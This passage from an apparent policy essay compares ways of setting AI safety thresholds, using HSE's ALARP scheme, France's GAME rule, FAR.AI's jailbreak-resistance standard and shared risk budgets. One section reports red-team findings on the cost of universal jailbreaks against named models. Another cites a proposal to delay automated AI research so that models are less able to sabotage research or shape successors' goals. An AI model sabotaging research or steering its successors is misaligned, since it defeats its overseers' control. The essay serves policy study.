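| Fifth | 0.5 | £10m | No | Yes |
| Sixth | 0.25 | £20m | No | No |

With a factor of 2, the developer can stop reducing the risk once the system causes 4 deaths a year, but with a factor of 10, it has to continue until the system causes one death every two years. Choosing the factor is a judgement about how much extra weight safety deserves.

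Inspectors usually don't need this calculation. HSE compares a company's measures with recognised good practice, which it settles in discussion with employers, trade unions and others. This is the relative part of the scheme, but HSE decides when the standard changes. A higher standard adopted by a few companies doesn't bind the rest until HSE has evaluated it. A company that has gone further than good practice may also relax to the recognised level. By contrast, OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than a weaker rival ties its minimum standard to whatever that rival does.

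HSE concedes that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. If an AI regulator copied the scheme, most of the benefit would probably come from the duty to keep improving. But that duty works best where good practice exists. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, how they compare, or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

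Like the NRC's cancer goal, HSE's figures limit the risk to each person rather than total deaths, so a "broadly acceptable" risk could kill about 50 people a year among 50 million users. HSE recognises that a low risk to each person can add up to an unacceptable total, and it has separate criteria for accidents that kill many people at once. It based those criteria on the risk from industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged barely tolerable after improvements. These criteria therefore also began as a comparison with a risk that society already accepted.

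#### What if the ceiling is wrong?

An absolute threshold for AI might rest on very poor estimates. Adding a relative threshold helps if the absolute one is too loose, because it can still stop a model that is much worse than its peers. It doesn't help if the absolute threshold is too strict, since a model has to pass both.

HSE treats its figures as guidelines, warns that numerical estimates can mislead when used alone, and expects stronger precautions as uncertainty grows. An AI regulator could do the same, and could publish the estimate behind its ceiling and a date for reviewing it. Developers would then have a reason to produce better evidence. They lack that reason if the regulator only compares them with each other.

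### At least as good as the last tramway

French law applies GAMAB, the European rule that a new transport system must be at least as good overall as existing ones, to metros and tramways under the name GAME. This sounds like a purely relative threshold, but the conditions on the comparison make it much stronger. In the guidance from the state service that oversees these systems, STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a developer proceeds roughly as follows:

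1. It obeys any safety regulations that apply, and normally follows current technical standards.
2. Where no relevant standard exists, it may compare its system with a similar one that has run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety fault.
3. It identifies every difference between the two systems. It also checks how standards have changed since the older system was designed, and closes or justifies each gap.
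4. If there is no suitable reference, as with a new invention, it analyses the risk of each possible accident and shows that the system meets a safety objective chosen in advance.

Under the third step, a new tramway can match an old one exactly and still fail because standards have risen. STRMTG also rules out approving a new system on the grounds that it is equivalent to an unsafe one.

STRMTG also restricts what "overall" can mean. A developer can't offset a higher risk of derailments, collisions or fires with a lower risk of hitting individual pedestrians. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a rule that fewer copyright violations can't offset more help with nerve agents. Nor can a tramway's developer take credit for passengers who would otherwise have travelled by road, which is more dangerous. STRMTG warns that this would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. An AI company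 claims similar credit if it defends a risky model by arguing that its users would otherwise choose a worse one.

Researchers at Université Gustave Eiffel are working on safety assessments for autonomous trains that use AI, using GAME as the standard. The principle suits these trains because a conventional train does the same job. It would be harder to apply to language models, since if the reference system needed two years of operating experience, a developer would often have to compare its new model with a far less capable one.

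### FAR.AI's floor of existing protections

AI has few technical standards of the kind French engineers start from. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published one for safeguards against misuse, called the Minimal Standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the standard defines the attacks a leading model should withstand, and that it includes only attacks that other developers' deployed defences already stop. The first version covers a base set of popular jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them.

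A developer can't object that the standard is technically impossible, because its competitors have already met it. FAR.AI tested four models for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as reusable methods that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

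FAR.AI bases its standard on the best-protected models, so a careless developer can't lower it for everyone else. HSE would be more cautious, since it doesn't treat the practice of a few leading companies as binding until it has considered the cost. FAR.AI would presumably reply that the missing defences need only reasonable investment. But it also notes that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady work.

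A floor of this kind can't rise above what the best developers have achieved, and that can be low. Stelling and colleagues found that a company with all its peers' best practices would still score only 54%. FAR.AI acknowledges that passing its standard doesn't certify a model as secure, and plans to raise the standard over time. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. Governments could also add a fixed limit for the most serious dangers, such as a minimum cost of finding a jailbreak. A terrorist group could afford $14,000, so if the true cost is close to that, a sensible limit might exclude even the two strongest models.

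### Targets that only tighten

A regulator could also combine a fixed ceiling with a relative target that follows the industry when it improves but never when it gets worse:

new limit = the lowest of the previous limit, 1.5 × the reference rate, and 1%

In the first example, the limit would be 1% in the first two periods and 0.75% in the third. If the reference rate returned to 2% in a fourth period, the limit under the simple combination would go back to 1% and D would pass again. With a target that only tightens, the limit would stay at 0.75% and D would still fail.

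Measurement error is a problem for such a target because a lucky result lowers it permanently. Suppose the reference model's true rate stays at 0.5%, and testers measure it every year with 12,000 new prompts. They would find about 60 violations each time, give or take eight. After ten years, the lowest count would probably be about 48, or 0.4%. The limit would have fallen from 0.75% to 0.6% even though no model had improved. Testers could reduce this effect by tightening the limit only after two or more results agree.

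The relative target may also become impossible to meet at a reasonable cost. British practice suggests an exception for developers who can show that the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. That comparison should also count the harmless requests a model would have to refuse. The exception should apply only to the relative target, because a product that exceeds the fixed ceiling is unsafe even if its developer can't afford to improve it.

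HSE says ALARP does not require standards to rise continually, and it accepts weaker controls when evidence shows a hazard is smaller than people thought. A target that can never loosen would be stricter than this and could make a mistake permanent. A better rule might let a regulator loosen the target because of new evidence about the harm, but never because other developers have become less safe.

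Targets that tighten over time could hurt newcomers, who would have to be as safe from their first day as companies with years of experience. For harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, a regulator could apply the fixed ceiling at once and phase in the relative target as the number of users rises. This concession would make little sense for biological weapons, where a single user could cause a catastrophe.

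### Replacing the reference on a schedule

If the reference changes whenever the industry does, a developer can fail the threshold without warning. A regulator could instead freeze the reference, announce when it will choose a new one, and publish the new reference's result before it takes effect.

Suppose the reference is frozen at 2% for all three periods, and the only rule is the relative limit of 1.5 times that rate. The limit stays at 3%, so B always passes and C always fails. If the regulator then adopts the third period's reference of 0.5%, the limit for the fourth period drops to 0.75%, but B's developer has had a full period to prepare.

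The disadvantage is that the limit can be out of date for years. The limit also depends on when the reference changes. If the regulator had been due to choose a new reference in the second period, the rate would have been 6% and the limit would have risen to 9%. The schedule therefore needs either a condition that each new reference be at least as safe as the old one or a fixed ceiling on the limit.

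A related proposal is based on the time since a model finished training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies should automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A company that finished a model in January could use it for this research from October. The rule would delay when an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

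An inspector would only need to know when training ended, which is easier to establish than how dangerous a model is. But the delay doesn't limit the danger, because a company that made a sudden leap could use the new model nine months later no matter how capable it was. The AI Futures Project itself calls this and its other options imperfect proxies for lowering risk.

### One limit for the whole industry

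Total risk can keep growing even if every developer meets its own limit, because more developers may enter the market. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk society is willing to accept from AI systems. A regulator that took this definition literally would have to set one limit for the industry and divide it among developers.

*CENTRY* shows the arithmetic of a divided budget, although it divides the risk of a single AI system among its data, hardware and model. The total budget is the sum of the three parts:

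total budget = data budget + hardware budget + model budget

Each part must also stay within its own share. Suppose each share is 3 units, and the risks are 1, 2 and 5. The total of 8 is below the limit of 9, but the system still fails because the model's risk of 5 exceeds its share. *CENTRY* describes the division as a practical convenience, since the parts interact and it isn't always possible to tell which one caused a failure. Developers would face the same difficulty if an attacker planned an operation with one company's model and wrote the code with another's.

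#### Who gets how much?

Suppose A gives a billion responses a month, B 100 million and C 10 million. At their current rates they together produce 6.7 million violations a month, and a regulator limits the total to 3 million. The table shows the violation rate each would have to meet under three ways of dividing that limit among them.

| Division | A (now 0.4%) | B (now 2%) | C (now 7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
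| Equal shares | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| In proportion to responses | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| In proportion to past violations | 0.18% | 0.9% | 3.1% |

Splitting the budget equally would require the safest chatbot to cut its violation rate by three-quarters, while the most dangerous could increase its rate. Splitting it in proportion to responses gives every chatbot the same maximum violation rate, and C would have to cut its rate by 96%. Splitting it in proportion to past violations requires a 55% cut from everyone, which rewards developers for past carelessness. Under all three methods, a newcomer would get nothing unless the regulator kept some of the budget in reserve.

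Selling the shares would avoid some of these arguments. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their total production of robots and computing power. Companies would bid for tradable permits, and the state would share the revenue among its citizens. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a yearly cap on the computation that companies use to serve consumers, under which a governing body would give out free allowances. It contrasts this with credit programmes, which give each company a baseline but don't limit the total, so emissions can keep rising as an economy grows.

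*Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* outlines a market in risk, in which organisations with strong safety practices could sell their spare allowance. Inspectors can count robots and computation, but this market would need an agreed unit of harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever a company emits it, while violations can range from an insult to a working plan for an attack. Companies would therefore have to trade allowances separately for each kind of harm, and a regulator would still have to choose the total.

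A proposal in Lawfare avoids dividing the budget in advance. If a disaster cost more than the responsible company could pay, the other leading developers would be jointly liable for the rest. If the damage were $1 trillion and the company could pay $200 billion, the others would owe $800 billion between them. Each developer would then have a financial reason to monitor the others. But joint liability works as a deterrent only if people survive to enforce it, so it can't replace a limit on the most extreme risks.

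### Which harm suits which design?

HSE's older rules on hazardous substances show how a regulator can design thresholds differently for different harms. In 2001, if scientists could identify a level of daily exposure with minimal risk, HSE normally set the limit there. When it couldn't identify a safe level, as was often the case for substances that cause cancer or asthma, it set a maximum based on what good practice could achieve, taking cost into account. AI developers face a similar range of harms, and the same threshold design won't suit every harm.

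| Kind of harm | Suitable design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common harms to users, such as bad medical advice | Fixed ceiling and a target that only tightens | Testers can measure failures, and developers can keep reducing them |
| Failures in a job that existing systems already do, such as driving trains | GAMAB, with no offsetting of disasters by smaller gains | There is a record of how safe the existing systems are |
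| Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks | Shared floor based on the best defences, plus a fixed limit for the gravest abilities | Attackers can move to the least protected model |
| Harms that accumulate across companies, such as mass fraud | Shared budget | The total matters more than any one company's rate |
| Loss of control and other possible catastrophes | Fixed conditions for release that outsiders can check | There is no safe record to compare with, and nobody can reliably measure a share of the risk |

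For possible catastrophes, relative targets can still push developers to copy a better safeguard, but meeting them shouldn't be enough for a release. HSE reasons that the consequences of some hazards are too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. An AI regulator that agreed would need the power to refuse a release even if the developer had the best safeguards in the industry.
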